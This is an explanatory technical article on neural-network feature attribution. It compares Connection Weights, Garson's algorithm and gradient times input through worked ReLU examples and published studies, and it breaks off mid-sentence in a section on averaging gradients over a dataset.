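# Multiplying weight-based importance scores by the input: Connection Weights, gradient times input and what their scores show

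## What is the difference between a global and a local importance score?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model by giving each of its inputs, or features, a number called an importance score. The features might be a loan applicant's age and income, the pixels of an image or the words of a review. A feature's global score is the same for every example, so it describes the model in general. Its local score applies to the model's prediction for one example, such as one applicant's chance of repaying, and changes from one applicant to the next.

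Many local scores multiply a number derived from the model's weights by the feature's value in the example. In a linear model, that number is the feature's coefficient. In a neural network, it can be a fixed combination of the weights, as in the Connection Weights method, or the slope of the network at the example, as in gradient times input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, formally defined attribution for a single example. For a model F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x) relative to a second input x′, the baseline. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, they suggest an all-black image as the baseline. In other settings,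 the baseline is often all zeros. A positive score means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. A classifier has one output per class, so anyone computing scores must first choose which class to explain.

### Weights, gates and slopes

A neural network computes its output in layers of small units. A unit takes the values xᵢ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

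zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

It then applies a nonlinear function to zⱼ and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every example. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers would reduce to one linear formula, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

A popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It works like a gate that, for a given input, either passes z through unchanged or blocks it.

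Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU that is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0.5 the unit receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the gate is on and the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At x = 2 the unit receives −1, so the gate is off and the output is 1, as it is for every x above 1.

The gradient of a network at an example is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. In the one-ReLU network, moving x from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the output from 0.50 to 0.51, so the slope there is 1. Moving x from 2.00 to 2.01 leaves the output at 1, so the slope there is 0. The weights are the same at both points, so the slopes differ only because the gate does.

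Real networks are far too large for this kind of arithmetic. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, points out that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. Nobody can follow them all, which is why one number per feature is appealing.

### The linear model

A linear model has no gates. It predicts

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

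where β₀ is the intercept and the other βs are the coefficients. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, use this formula to explain the two levels. The coefficients are the global scores, since they do not depend on x. The products β₁x₁, …, βₚxₚ are the local scores. Moving the intercept to the left-hand side gives ŷ − β₀ = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, so the local scores add up to the prediction less the intercept. The intercept is also what the model predicts when every feature is zero. With an all-zero baseline, then, the scores account for the whole difference between the output and the output at the baseline, a property that attribution researchers call completeness.

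It is tempting to read importance straight off the coefficients. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, shows what goes wrong with a formula for a car's horsepower:

horsepower = 2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9

Top speed is in miles per hour, length in metres and engine displacement in cubic centimetres. Length has by far the largest coefficient, but it contributes least for a car with a top speed of 120 mph, a length of 4.5 metres and a displacement of 2,000 cc. The products are about 296 for speed, −59 for length and 126 for displacement, and adding the intercept gives 156 horsepower. Length's coefficient is large mainly because a metre is a large unit for measuring cars. In centimetres the coefficient shrinks to −0.1313, but the product, −0.1313 × 450, is still −59.

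The usual fix is to divide each variable by its standard deviation before comparing coefficients. Rousseeuw notes that this cannot work for categorical variables, such as the purpose of a loan. He prefers to compute each variable's term for every case in the data and compare how widely the terms spread. This method also gives one number per variable for the whole dataset, but it requires data as well as coefficients.

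A global score describes the whole dataset, so it doesn't explain why the prediction for one case was high or low. Rousseeuw explains individual predictions for 1,000 German loan applications using a logistic regression, which adds up the terms of a linear formula and converts the total into a probability. Rousseeuw measures each term from its average over the dataset instead of from zero. A longer loan lowers the predicted chance of success, so the coefficient for duration is negative. But the first applicant, a woman in her sixties, wants a small loan to buy a television, and duration counts in her favour because her loan is shorter than average. Duration therefore has a negative global score and a positive local score for her, and both are correct. All her other terms are also above average except the one for her high interest rate, and the model gives the loan a more than 90% chance of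 success.

### Which investment matters more?

The two kinds of score can also rank features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts an investor's total capital C in ten years from two investments, x₁ and x₂:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Suppose that the investor has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂.

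| | Coefficient | Amount invested | Coefficient × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.05 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| x₂ | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | | $115,000 |

(The paper prints the second product as $1,000. This is a slip: ten times 1,000 is 10,000, and the paper's own total of $115,000 requires it.)

x₂ has the larger coefficient, but x₁ has the larger product. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the coefficients, because a dollar in x₂ grows to $10 and a dollar in x₁ to $1.05, whatever the investor already owns. To explain where the $115,000 came from, the investor should look at the products, which show that x₁ accounts for about 91% of it. The ranking by products depends on the amounts invested. x₁ contributes more only if it is more than about 9.5 times as large as x₂, so with $1,000 in each, x₂ would rank first by both measures.

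The same two questions come up with loans. The second applicant in Rousseeuw's data is a young man who wants a larger and longer loan, and his predicted chance of success is 48%. The formula's terms for him explain that figure, but the full formula would be more useful to him if he wanted to change it. Rousseeuw worries about this, because the applicant could raise the prediction to 89% by stating a different purpose, asking for fewer months and getting his mother to apply in his place.

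### Why the linear model is the exact case

In the investment model, removing x₁ lowers the total by $105,000 no matter how much is in x₂, and removing both investments lowers it by the sum of the two products. Each local score is therefore the exact effect of removing that feature, and the scores for any group of features add up to the exact effect of removing the group.

With even a single ReLU, it can be impossible for feature scores to match the effect of every removal. Take f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs at 1, so that the output is 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, so each feature would need a score of 1. But setting both to zero also lowers the output by only 1, while the scores add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the scores from gradient times input and four other attribution methods match the effect of removing every possible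 group of features if and only if the model behaves linearly. In that case, all five methods give the same scores.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, ask which scores a method can give for a linear model if it obeys three common rules: the scores must satisfy completeness, a feature that never affects the output must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sum of their scores. A linear model is a sum of pieces that each depend on one feature. By the first two rules, feature j's score for the piece βⱼxⱼ must be the piece's whole change from the baseline, βⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), and the other features must get zero. By the third rule, these scores add up to the scores for the whole model. With a zero baseline, each feature's score is its coefficient times its value.

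For smooth nonlinear models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that any method that follows the rules gives scores equal to the slope times (x − x′) plus a remainder. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and the scores do not react too sharply to small changes in the model, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, M measures how strongly the model curves, and L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. A linear model has M = 0, so the remainder is zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the rules are too restrictive, because any method that follows them may inherit the weaknesses of gradient times input.

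The slope appears in that result because it serves as the coefficient. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) notes that the two are the same number in a linear model. In a deep network, the slope is the coefficient of a linear approximation that holds near one example. Sundararajan and colleagues call the slope times the feature value "a reasonable starting point" for attribution, but use their one-ReLU network to show how it can fail. At x = 0.5, the product is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the rise in the output since x = 0. At x = 2, the product is 0 × 2 = 0, although the output has risen from 0 to 1.

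### Two meanings of "global" and "local"

Papers use "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients in the investment example local and the products global, because they define the terms by how far a feature moves. In their usage, a local method describes how the output responds to an infinitesimally small change in the input, and a global method describes the whole effect of a feature compared with a baseline. Koenen and Wright use the words the other way round, because they define them by how many examples a score covers.

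Both usages are in use today. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, follow Ancona and colleagues, and warn that another paper defines the terms differently. The documentation of Captum, a library of attribution methods for networks built in PyTorch, also follows Ancona and colleagues. In Captum, an option sets whether the scores include multiplication by the input, and the method counts as local if they don't. By contrast, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the coefficients of a linear model as the global attribution, and *Methods Overview* reserves "local" for explanations of individual predictions.

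From here on the words have Koenen and Wright's meaning: global for all examples, local for one.

| Quantity | Meaning used from here on | Ancona and colleagues' meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of a linear model | global | local |
| Coefficient × feature value | local | global |
| Slope of a nonlinear network at one example | local | local |
| Slope × feature value (gradient times input) | local | global |

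The two usages agree only in the third row, which is easy to misread. The slope of a nonlinear network is local even before it is multiplied by the input, because it changes from example to example as gates switch on and off. A global score for such a network has to come from either an average over a dataset or the weights alone. Statisticians have long had a version of the average for linear models, the coefficient times the feature's mean, which Achen advocated in 1982 and Grömping lists as "level importance".

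## How is a global score computed from the weights and made local?

Connection Weights computes a global score from the weights alone. Julian Olden and Donald Jackson described the method in *Ecological Modelling* in 2002. At the time, ecologists had begun to use neural networks but could not say which variables drove the predictions.

An input reaches the output along many paths, each of which passes through one unit in every hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output). Connection Weights multiplies the weights along each path and then adds up the products. For a network with one hidden layer, de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, write the score of input i for output j as

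Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ · Wₖⱼ

where Wᵢₖ is the weight from the input to hidden unit k and Wₖⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + 3x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

It has no biases, and both units connect to the output with a weight of 1. Four paths lead from the inputs to y.

| Path | Weights | Product |
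|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| x₁ → h₂ → y | −2 and 1 | −2 |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | −1 and 1 | −1 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | 3 and 1 | 3 |

The two products for x₁ add up to 0 and the two for x₂ add up to 2, so the global scores are (0, 2).

### From paths to matrices

Nobody could list the paths in a larger network. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, 10,000 paths run from every input to every output. Matrix multiplication adds them all up without listing them. Let W₁ be the table of weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let W₂ and W₃ be the tables for the next two steps. The manual of innsight, Koenen and Wright's R package for explaining neural networks, gives the scores as the product

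W₁ · W₂ · W₃

Each row of the result corresponds to an input and each column to an output, so a classifier gets a separate set of scores for each class. Language model researchers multiply the matrices between two components in much the same way and call the result a virtual weight.

Koenen and Wright also give a rule that works backwards, one layer at a time. The output of interest gets a score of 1, and any others get 0. Each unit in the layer below then gets the sum of its outgoing weights, each multiplied by the score of the unit it leads to. In the two-unit network, h₁ and h₂ both get 1, so x₁ gets 2 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 0 and x₂ gets (−1) × 1 + 3 × 1 = 2.

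The calculation leaves out all biases and activation functions. Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance*, show when this does no harm. If every unit simply passes on its weighted sum, a network with one hidden layer computes

y = (xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ = xW₁W₂ + (b₁W₂ + b₂)

The biases only add a constant, and W₁W₂ contains the exact coefficients of a linear model. Without its ReLUs, the two-unit network would be

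y = (2x₁ − x₂) + (−2x₁ + 3x₂) = 2x₂

and the scores (0, 2) would be its coefficients. x₁ would have no effect at all.

With the ReLUs in place, x₁ affects y. At x = (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is off and y is 3. Raising x₁ to 3 raises h₁ to 5 and leaves h₂ off, so y rises to 5. Connection Weights gives x₁ a score of zero because it subtracts the path through h₂, even though h₂ outputs zero at both points.

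Biases can make the mismatch worse because they affect which units switch on. If h₁ had a bias of −100, it would never switch on for inputs between 0 and 50, and the network would reduce to y = ReLU(−2x₁ + 3x₂). Raising x₁ could then only lower the output or leave it unchanged, but the scores would still be (0, 2).

*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) similarly argues that once a unit is inactive, its outgoing weights no longer reflect its importance, so measures built from products of weights are unlikely to work well in deeper networks. The paper adds that researchers developed these measures for networks with a single hidden layer. The matrix product can be computed for a network of any depth, but it leaves out the gates that each extra layer adds. The problem already appears with one hidden layer, as the two-unit network shows.

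### Garson's algorithm

An older method, which Garson published in 1991, also works from the weights but discards their signs. For each hidden unit, it takes the absolute values of the incoming weights and converts them into shares that add up to 1. It then averages each input's shares over the hidden units, giving more weight to units with a stronger connection to the output. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, which models the processing of plant material, gives a formula that one can simplify to

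Gᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ|vⱼ| / Σⱼ|vⱼ|, where sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ|wₖⱼ|

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. In the two-unit network, x₁ has a share of 2/3 in h₁ and 2/5 in h₂. The two output weights are equal, so x₁'s importance is the average of these shares, 8/15 or about 53%. x₂ gets the remaining 47%. Garson's algorithm ranks x₁ slightly above x₂, whereas Connection Weights gives x₁ a score of zero.

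Papers use Garson's name for formulas that are not equivalent. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory, puts the output weight vⱼ in both the numerator and denominator of each unit's fraction, so it cancels. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* prints the simplified formula, without the output weights. A hidden unit that barely affects the output then counts as much as one that dominates it. If the two-unit network computed y = h₁ + 0.01·h₂, x₁'s importance would rise to 66% with the output weights kept but stay at 53% with them cancelled.

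Niño-Adan and colleagues give another version, which multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values. Paths with opposite signs can then cancel, as they do in Connection Weights, and the original two-unit network gets 0% for x₁ and 100% for x₂. To interpret a "Garson importance" of 30%, a reader therefore has to know which formula was used.

The argument for keeping the signs is that they suggest whether an input raises or lowers the output. *Variable importance using connection weights*, a help page for the R package NeuralNetTools, which has functions for both methods, also counts cancellation as an advantage, because absolute values may be misleading when an input raises the output along one path and lowers it along another.

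That argument holds when both paths are active. At x = (1, 1), both units in the two-unit network are on, so the two effects of x₁ cancel and Garson's 53% exaggerates its influence. At (2, 1), only h₁ is on, so the effects don't cancel and the zero from Connection Weights is misleading. Each method gives x₁ the same score in both cases because the weights are the same.

### Which method ranks variables correctly?

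Early comparisons of such methods used real ecological data. According to De Oña and Garrido, a 2003 review by Gevrey and colleagues rated a slope-based method best and a stepwise procedure that adds or removes inputs worst. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that such a comparison cannot show which method is accurate, because nobody knows the true importance of variables in real data.

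They used Monte Carlo simulation instead, generating random data from numerical relationships they had defined, so that they could compare each method's ranking of the variables with the true ranking. Connection Weights reached an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, and the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly. The others found only the first few important variables or none. Garson's algorithm did worst, although it was the method ecologists used most.

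Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, came to the opposite conclusion in the same journal. Garson's method was preferable to Connection Weights in every sample he simulated. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological shortcomings, and he designed his simulation to avoid them.

The shape of the simulated relationships could produce a reversal like this. Take a network that computes the absolute value of its input:

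ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

The output depends entirely on x, but the two paths have products of 1 and −1, so Connection Weights gives x a score of zero, while Garson's algorithm gives it 100%. In data where outcomes are worst at both extremes, such as crop yields in very dry and very wet years, a method that keeps signs can miss an important variable. Keeping the signs should help when each variable only raises or only lowers the outcome. The result of a simulation therefore depends on the kinds of relationship its designers chose, and neither study shows which method would do better on a new network.

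Researchers still use Connection Weights. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses it to rank genes in a network that reconstructs blood pressure values, while noting that no importance method is a gold standard. Genes that earlier studies had repeatedly linked to blood pressure ranked relatively high. This is some evidence that the ranking was sensible in this case, but it does not test the scores of the other genes.

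### Retraining the network

Training starts from random weights, so training twice on the same data usually produces two different sets of weights. De Oña and Garrido measured how much this affects importance scores. They trained networks to predict bus users' satisfaction from their ratings of 12 aspects of the service, such as frequency, punctuality and cleanliness. The data came from 858 surveys in Granada, Spain.

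De Oña and Garrido trained 50 networks at each hidden-layer size from 1 to 30 units, 1,500 in all. Six hidden units gave the lowest average error. They then compared the 50 networks of that size, which differed only in their random starting weights. With Connection Weights, any of the 12 variables could have any relative importance between 0% and 100%, depending on the network. Methods that measure how the output responds to a changed input gave somewhat steadier results. Frequency, for example, always scored above 70% when they moved it through its range, and above 55% when they added noise to it. They still found the rankings from all four methods they tested too unpredictable to rely on.

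Part of the reason for such instability is that different weights can produce the same predictions. Compare two small networks:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x)

If x is never negative, the extra unit in g never switches on, and the two networks give identical outputs. But x has a score of 1 in f and 1 − 5 = −4 in g. Training on a dataset without negative values therefore provides no basis for choosing between the networks, even though their scores imply opposite effects of x on the output. NeuralNetTools warns users not to compare scores between models, and advises using only their relative sign and size within one model.

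De Oña and Garrido recommend averaging the scores over all 50 networks. After averaging, the four methods produced similar rankings, which also matched what researchers had found with other techniques. The averaged scores are useful for learning what matters to bus passengers, but less useful for explaining a particular network, because they may not describe any of the 50.

Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, prefer to average a network's slopes over a dataset, and say that Connection Weights relies heavily on the network's structure and starting weights. They tested their method on simulated data by training 50 networks with 1 hidden unit, 50 with 10 and 50 with 20. Once the networks had enough units to predict accurately, the average slopes barely varied. In Granada, however, the slope-based method was the least stable of the four. The two results may be compatible, because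 Pizarroso and colleagues claim stability only for networks that predict the output precisely, and satisfaction ratings are probably much harder to predict than simulated data.

The two kinds of global score can also agree. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network with five hidden units to identify iris species from four measurements of the flower. For the species *setosa*, the Connection Weights scores were similar to the average slopes. Garson's scores resembled a measure that squares the slopes before averaging them, which removes their signs. Connection Weights and Garson's algorithm were also the fastest methods they timed, because the amount of computation does not grow with the number of examples.

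### The localised variant in innsight

innsight can turn a Connection Weights score into a local score by multiplying it by the feature's value:

rᵢ(x) = xᵢ · (W₁W₂W₃)ᵢ

Koenen and Wright say that gradient times input inspired this extension. Olden and his colleagues had proposed only the global method.

A user first passes the trained network to `convert()`, which makes a copy that the package can analyse. Calling `run_cw()` on the copy returns the global scores and needs no data. For local scores, the user sets `times_input` to `TRUE` and supplies the examples to explain. The result has one score for each combination of example, feature and output, so ten examples with four features and three outputs give 120 scores.

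The examples must have the same format and scale as the network's usual input. Before training, people often standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights then apply to the standardised values, so the user should supply those. A feature at its average gets a local score of zero, because its standardised value is zero. Niño-Adan and colleagues point out that the global score is also on the standardised scale, and they divide it by the feature's standard deviation to recover its effect per original unit. For example, a global score of 2 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 0.2 per original unit.

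For the two-unit network, the localised scores at two inputs are:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y | Localised scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 7 | 7 | (0, 6) | 6 |

The scores add up to the output that the network would give without its biases and activation functions. In both rows, they fall short of the real output by 1 because one unit receives −1, which its ReLU sets to 0. That unit is h₂ at (2, 1) and h₁ at (1, 3). In other networks, the sum can be much further from the real output, either above or below it. Completeness is therefore not guaranteed, so a user cannot read the scores as shares of the prediction.

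innsight's output has a column for the total that a method's scores should reach. In the manual's example for Connection Weights, which uses the global variant, this column is empty. The example also shows how little the calculation requires. The manual builds a network with five inputs named car, cat, dog, plane and horse, and computes their scores without ever training it. The scores range from −0.156 for dog to 0.230 for cat, but they reflect only the network's random starting weights.

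A feature's localised score depends only on that feature's value in the example, so multiplying by the input does not recover the information that the global score left out. If a feature is never negative, its score cannot be positive for one example and negative for another. In a loan model, the same amount of extra income would count equally for an applicant with large debts and one with none, even if the network had learned to treat them differently.

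The localised variant is particularly doubtful for images. Koenen and Wright say that global scores are generally unsuitable for image data, because a pixel's importance depends less on its exact position than on the pixels around it, which vary from image to image. The localised variant multiplies a fixed score for each pixel position by the pixel's value, so it still ignores the surrounding pixels. Nevertheless, Koenen applies it to a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, in *innsight*'s introductory guide.

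There seems to be no published test of the localised variant. The simulations by Olden and colleagues and by Fischer compared rankings of variables, not explanations of single predictions, so even the 0.92 does not directly support the localised scores.

The two-unit network shows how such an explanation can fail. Its global score for x₁ is zero, so the localised score is also zero on every example. Yet a small increase in x₁ raises the output at (2, 1) and lowers it at (1, 3). Gradient times input gives x₁ a nonzero score at both points.

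## When does weights times input agree with gradient times input?

Gradient times input scores a feature by multiplying its value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies each input xᵢ by the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, which has to be computed separately for each example. Localised Connection Weights multiplies xᵢ by a fixed number instead. For some networks and some examples, that number equals the slope.

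Gradient times input began as a way to make saliency maps clearer. These maps, which Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013 to explain image classifiers, shade each pixel by the size of its slope. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported that multiplying the slopes by the pixel values improved the maps substantially. They were comparing the product with their own method, DeepLIFT, and they showed the improvement in example images but did not measure it. They also gave a mathematical reason for the product that does not depend on how the maps look.

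### What the Taylor expansion drops

That reason is the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a linear formula. For an example x and any other input z,

f(z) = f(x) + Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + ε

where the slopes are those at x, and the remainder ε is whatever the linear formula misses. Setting z to zero and rearranging gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + f(0) − ε

Each term of the sum is one feature's gradient times input score. Koenen and Wright point out that the method leaves out the other two terms, the output at zero and the remainder. The sum therefore estimates how much the output would fall if every feature were set to zero.

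In a linear model, the remainder ε is zero and f(0) is the intercept, so the estimate is exact. In other models, the remainder is sure to be small only when z is close to x, and zero can be far from a real example. In the one-ReLU network at x = 2, gradient times input gives 0, so the remainder is the entire output of 1.

### Weights with gates between them

For a network with two hidden layers, the Connection Weights scores are W₁ · W₂ · W₃. The gradient of a ReLU network is the same product with a matrix of gates after each hidden layer:

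W₁ · D₁(x) · W₂ · D₂(x) · W₃

Each D is a diagonal matrix, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Its diagonal has one entry per unit, which is 1 if the unit's gate is on for the input x and 0 if it is off. Multiplying by D keeps the weights of the units that are on and replaces the weights of the others with zeros. If every gate is on, the D matrices change nothing, and the gradient equals the Connection Weights score.

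(Researchers differ on what to do when a unit receives exactly zero, where the slope of a ReLU is undefined. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) counts the gate as on, and Pizarroso and colleagues count it as off. The choice rarely matters, because few inputs land exactly on the boundary.)

In the two-unit network from the previous section, h₁ receives 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ receives −2x₁ + 3x₂. At (2, 1), h₁ receives 3 and h₂ receives −1, so only h₁ is on. The gate matrix keeps the weights into h₁, which are 2 and −1, and removes the weights into h₂. Both output weights are 1, so the gradient is (2, −1). Multiplying by the input gives scores of (4, −1).

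| Input (x₁, x₂) | Units that are on | Output y | Gradient | Gradient times input | Localised Connection Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | h₁ | 3 | (2, −1) | (4, −1) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 3) | h₂ | 7 | (−2, 3) | (−2, 9) | (0, 6) |
| (1, 1) | h₁ and h₂ | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

In every row, the gradient times input scores add up to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that this holds for any ReLU network without biases. Their proof uses the fact that multiplying such a network's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Shrinking an example towards zero therefore switches no gates, and the output goes to f(0) = 0 in a straight line. Both terms that the Taylor expansion drops are therefore zero.

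With biases, the scores may no longer add up to the output. If h₁ had a bias of 4, the output at (2, 1) would be 7, but the gradient would stay the same, so the scores would still add up to 3. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the missing amount is always the sum of each bias times the slope of the output with respect to it, here 4 × 1. The gap can be large in practical networks. They count the stored averages in batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, as implicit biases, and find that these are often much larger than the explicit ones.

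A bias can still change the gradient by switching a gate. With the bias of −100 from the previous section, h₁ would be off at (2, 1), and the gradient there would be (0, 0).

### Which paths make the difference?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, call a path active for an input if all the gates along it are on. The slope for a feature is the sum of the weight products over the active paths that start from it. Connection Weights adds up the products over all paths, so

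Connection Weights score − slope = sum of the weight products over the inactive paths

Multiplying both sides by xᵢ gives the difference between the two local scores. At (2, 1), the two paths through h₂ are inactive. Their products are −2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, which are the differences between (0, 2) and (2, −1). Multiplied by the inputs, they become −4 and 3. These add up to −1, which is why the localised Connection Weights scores added up to 1 less than the output.

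The inactive paths soon outnumber the active ones as a network gets deeper. Lakshminarayanan and Singh expect about half the gates in each layer to be on before training. One of their networks, which classifies images of handwritten digits, has 784 input pixels and four hidden layers of 128 units, so it has about 210 billion paths. If half the gates in each layer are on, only one path in 16 is active, or about 13 billion, but Connection Weights also includes the other 197 billion in its sum.

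Those extra paths do not cancel out, so the two scores can diverge quickly as depth increases. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) models an untrained network as one with independent random weights, in which the products along different paths are uncorrelated. If one also treats the gates as independent of the weights, the correlation between the Connection Weights score and the slope is the square root of the share of paths that are active. With half the gates on, the correlation is 0.71 for one hidden layer, 0.25 for four and 0.03 for ten. These figures do not apply to trained networks, because training changes both weights and gates.

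Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested how much of what a trained network has learned is in its gates. They used two networks, one that sets the gates for each image and one that supplies the weights. They took the gates from a network already trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and kept them fixed while training new weights from a random start. This pair classified 79.7% of test images correctly, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary ReLU network. With gates from an untrained network, accuracy was 67.1%.

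They conclude that the gates store almost all the information the network has learned. That is a little strong, since another of their architectures reached only 63% with frozen gates, compared with 67% with ordinary training, and they still had to train weights to go with the gates in every case. But the learned gates added more than 12 percentage points in the first comparison, and Connection Weights does not use them.

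### When do the scores match?

For a ReLU network, the two local scores for a feature are equal if the feature's value is zero or if the products of the weights along its inactive paths add up to zero. The sum is zero when there are no inactive paths, as in a network without activation functions or in a ReLU network at any example that activates every unit, such as (1, 1) in the two-unit network.

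A ReLU network has every gate on for a whole dataset if the inputs, the weights into the hidden units and the biases are all positive, because no hidden unit can then receive a negative value. Trained networks usually don't meet this condition because they have weights of both signs.

Connection Weights and gradient times input can disagree even when the network behaves linearly on the data. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input and the other methods they tested gave equivalent scores on a shallow network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. That network was nearly linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. They did not test Connection Weights, which could still have disagreed, as it did for the network g(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x) on positive data. The gate of g's extra unit is always off on that data, so g is linear there, but Connection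 Weights still counts the unit's weights.

### Sigmoid, tanh and soft gates

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth activation functions that flatten out at both ends. With either one, each diagonal entry of D is the slope of the activation function at the value that unit receives, instead of 0 or 1.

| Value received, z | ReLU slope | Sigmoid slope | Tanh slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.25 | 1 |
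| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The sigmoid's slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), never exceeds 0.25, so a gradient that passes through a hidden layer of sigmoid units can never equal the product of the weights along a path. Tanh has a slope of 1 − tanh²(z), which equals 1 only at zero. (Pizarroso and colleagues mistakenly print it as 1 − tanh(z).) A tanh network therefore comes close to matching Connection Weights only when all its units receive values near zero.

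If all the slopes in a layer were equal, they would shrink every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged, but they usually differ. Replacing the ReLUs in the two-unit network with tanh changes the gradient at (2, 1) from (2, −1) to about (−0.82, 1.25). The input to h₁ is 3, where tanh is almost flat, so most of the gradient now comes through h₂. Both signs have flipped, but Connection Weights still gives (0, 2) because the weights are the same.

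A final sigmoid in a network with one output is less of a problem, because it multiplies all the slopes for an example by the same number and so cannot change their order. Shrikumar and colleagues avoided even this scaling by computing scores for the value that enters the final activation function, and innsight also ignores that function by default.

Some newer activation functions are closer to a ReLU. SiLU, for instance, multiplies z by a soft gate, σ(z), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The entries of D can then be either the gates or the slopes of the activation function. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) uses the gates, whereas the gradient uses the slopes, which also include the effect of z on the gate. The two are equal for a ReLU, but for SiLU they can have opposite signs. At z = −2, the gate is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09. In a SiLU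 network without biases, scores based on the gates add up exactly to the output, while gradient times input scores generally do not.

A drawback of hard gates is that scores can jump when a gate switches. Moving the input of the two-unit network from (1, 1.99) to (1, 2.01) raises the output only from 3.98 to 4.03, but it also switches h₁ off, so the gradient times input scores go from (0, 3.98) to (−2, 6.03).

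To reduce such jumps, Satkiewicz and colleagues soften the gates when they compute an explanation, without changing the network's predictions. They replace each ReLU gate with Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ sets the amount of softening. When τ is close to zero, this gives the ordinary gradient. When τ is very large, every gate is close to one half, and the result is approximately the Connection Weights score halved once for each hidden layer.

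In tests on three image classifiers, their variants did better than the corresponding gradient methods in 46 of 60 comparisons. This suggests that keeping part of what a barely closed gate would have let through can help. The result is not evidence for treating all gates alike, as Connection Weights does.

### Averaging the gradient over a dataset

Averaging the slopes over a dataset gives a global score that does depend on the gates. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the average slope of output j with respect to input i is

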